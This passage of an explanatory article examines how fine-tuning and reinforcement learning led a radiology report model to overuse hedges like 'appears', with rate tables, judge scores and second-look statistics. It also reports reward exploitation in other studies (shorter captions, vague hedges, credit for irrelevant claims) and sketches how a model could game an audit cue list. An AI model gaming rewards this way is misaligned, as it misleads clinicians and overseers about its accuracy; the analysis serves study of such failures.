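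The last stage was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. The reward had four parts: the format of the report, its clinical accuracy, the coherence of the reasoning, and how well each re-examined region matched the sentence about it. No part rewarded hedging directly. Even so, the system came to use a few hedges far more often than radiologists do, as these rates per 1,000 words show:

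| Phrase | Radiologists | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "appears" | 2.03 | 4.34 | 8.11 |
| "suggestive of" | 0.49 | 2.17 | 4.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the overuse began in fine-tuning and that reinforcement learning amplified it. They don't state whether the system's word counts include its reasoning, where the training examples put the hedges. If the counts do include it, part of the gap between the first two columns comes from comparing reasoning with finished reports. The rise from the second column to the third is more reliable, because the system wrote in the same format at both stages.

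The reward for re-examined regions may have encouraged hedging indirectly, since the system could earn it only by looking again, and the training examples paired each second look with a hedge. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because "appears" still rose to 6.65 when the researchers removed it.

There is little evidence that the system's hedges became better placed during reinforcement learning, although it would appear much more cautious if judged by a hedge count. GPT-4o scored 50 samples of the system's reasoning from 1 to 5. The average score for placing hedges appropriately rose from 2.38 to 2.56, a difference small enough to be chance, while the average for faithfulness to the radiologist's report fell from 2.38 to 2.26.

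The second looks, which hedges are meant to trigger, were not well targeted either. About 35 per cent of the test images needed one. After fine-tuning, the system looked again at 25.5 per cent of images and caught 25.6 per cent of those that needed it, which is what choosing at random would achieve. After reinforcement learning it looked again at 51.6 per cent and caught 64.3 per cent. By those figures, about 44 per cent of its second looks were needed. (An appendix gives the rate of second looks as 74.5 per cent, which would make that figure 30 per cent, worse than random.)

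Other rewards have produced different distortions. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of image captions, models rewarded with a single overall score made fewer false claims partly by writing shorter captions that left out more facts. The researchers' own reward counts errors claim by claim, which a model could exploit with vague phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B". They therefore told the judge to count a hedge as an error when the image is clear, and reduced the reward further when a caption contained too many hedges. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes the opposite problem. Its reward for supported claims also gave credit for irrelevant and repeated ones, and the model exploited this.

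An audit measure used as a reward needs a separate check that plays no part in the training. Suppose the hospital rewards its model for a low apparent inflation rate, as measured by a cue list that recognises 80 per cent of surviving hedges (*r* = 0.80). The apparent rate is 42 per cent and the true rate is 27.5 per cent. The model could learn to favour hedges on the list, which might raise *r* to 0.95. The apparent rate would then fall to 31 per cent, even though the model had restored no lost hedges. If the team kept using the old value of *r*, its corrected rate would fall from 27.5 to 14 per cent, and only a new hand-labelled sample would show that the true rate was still 27.5 per cent.
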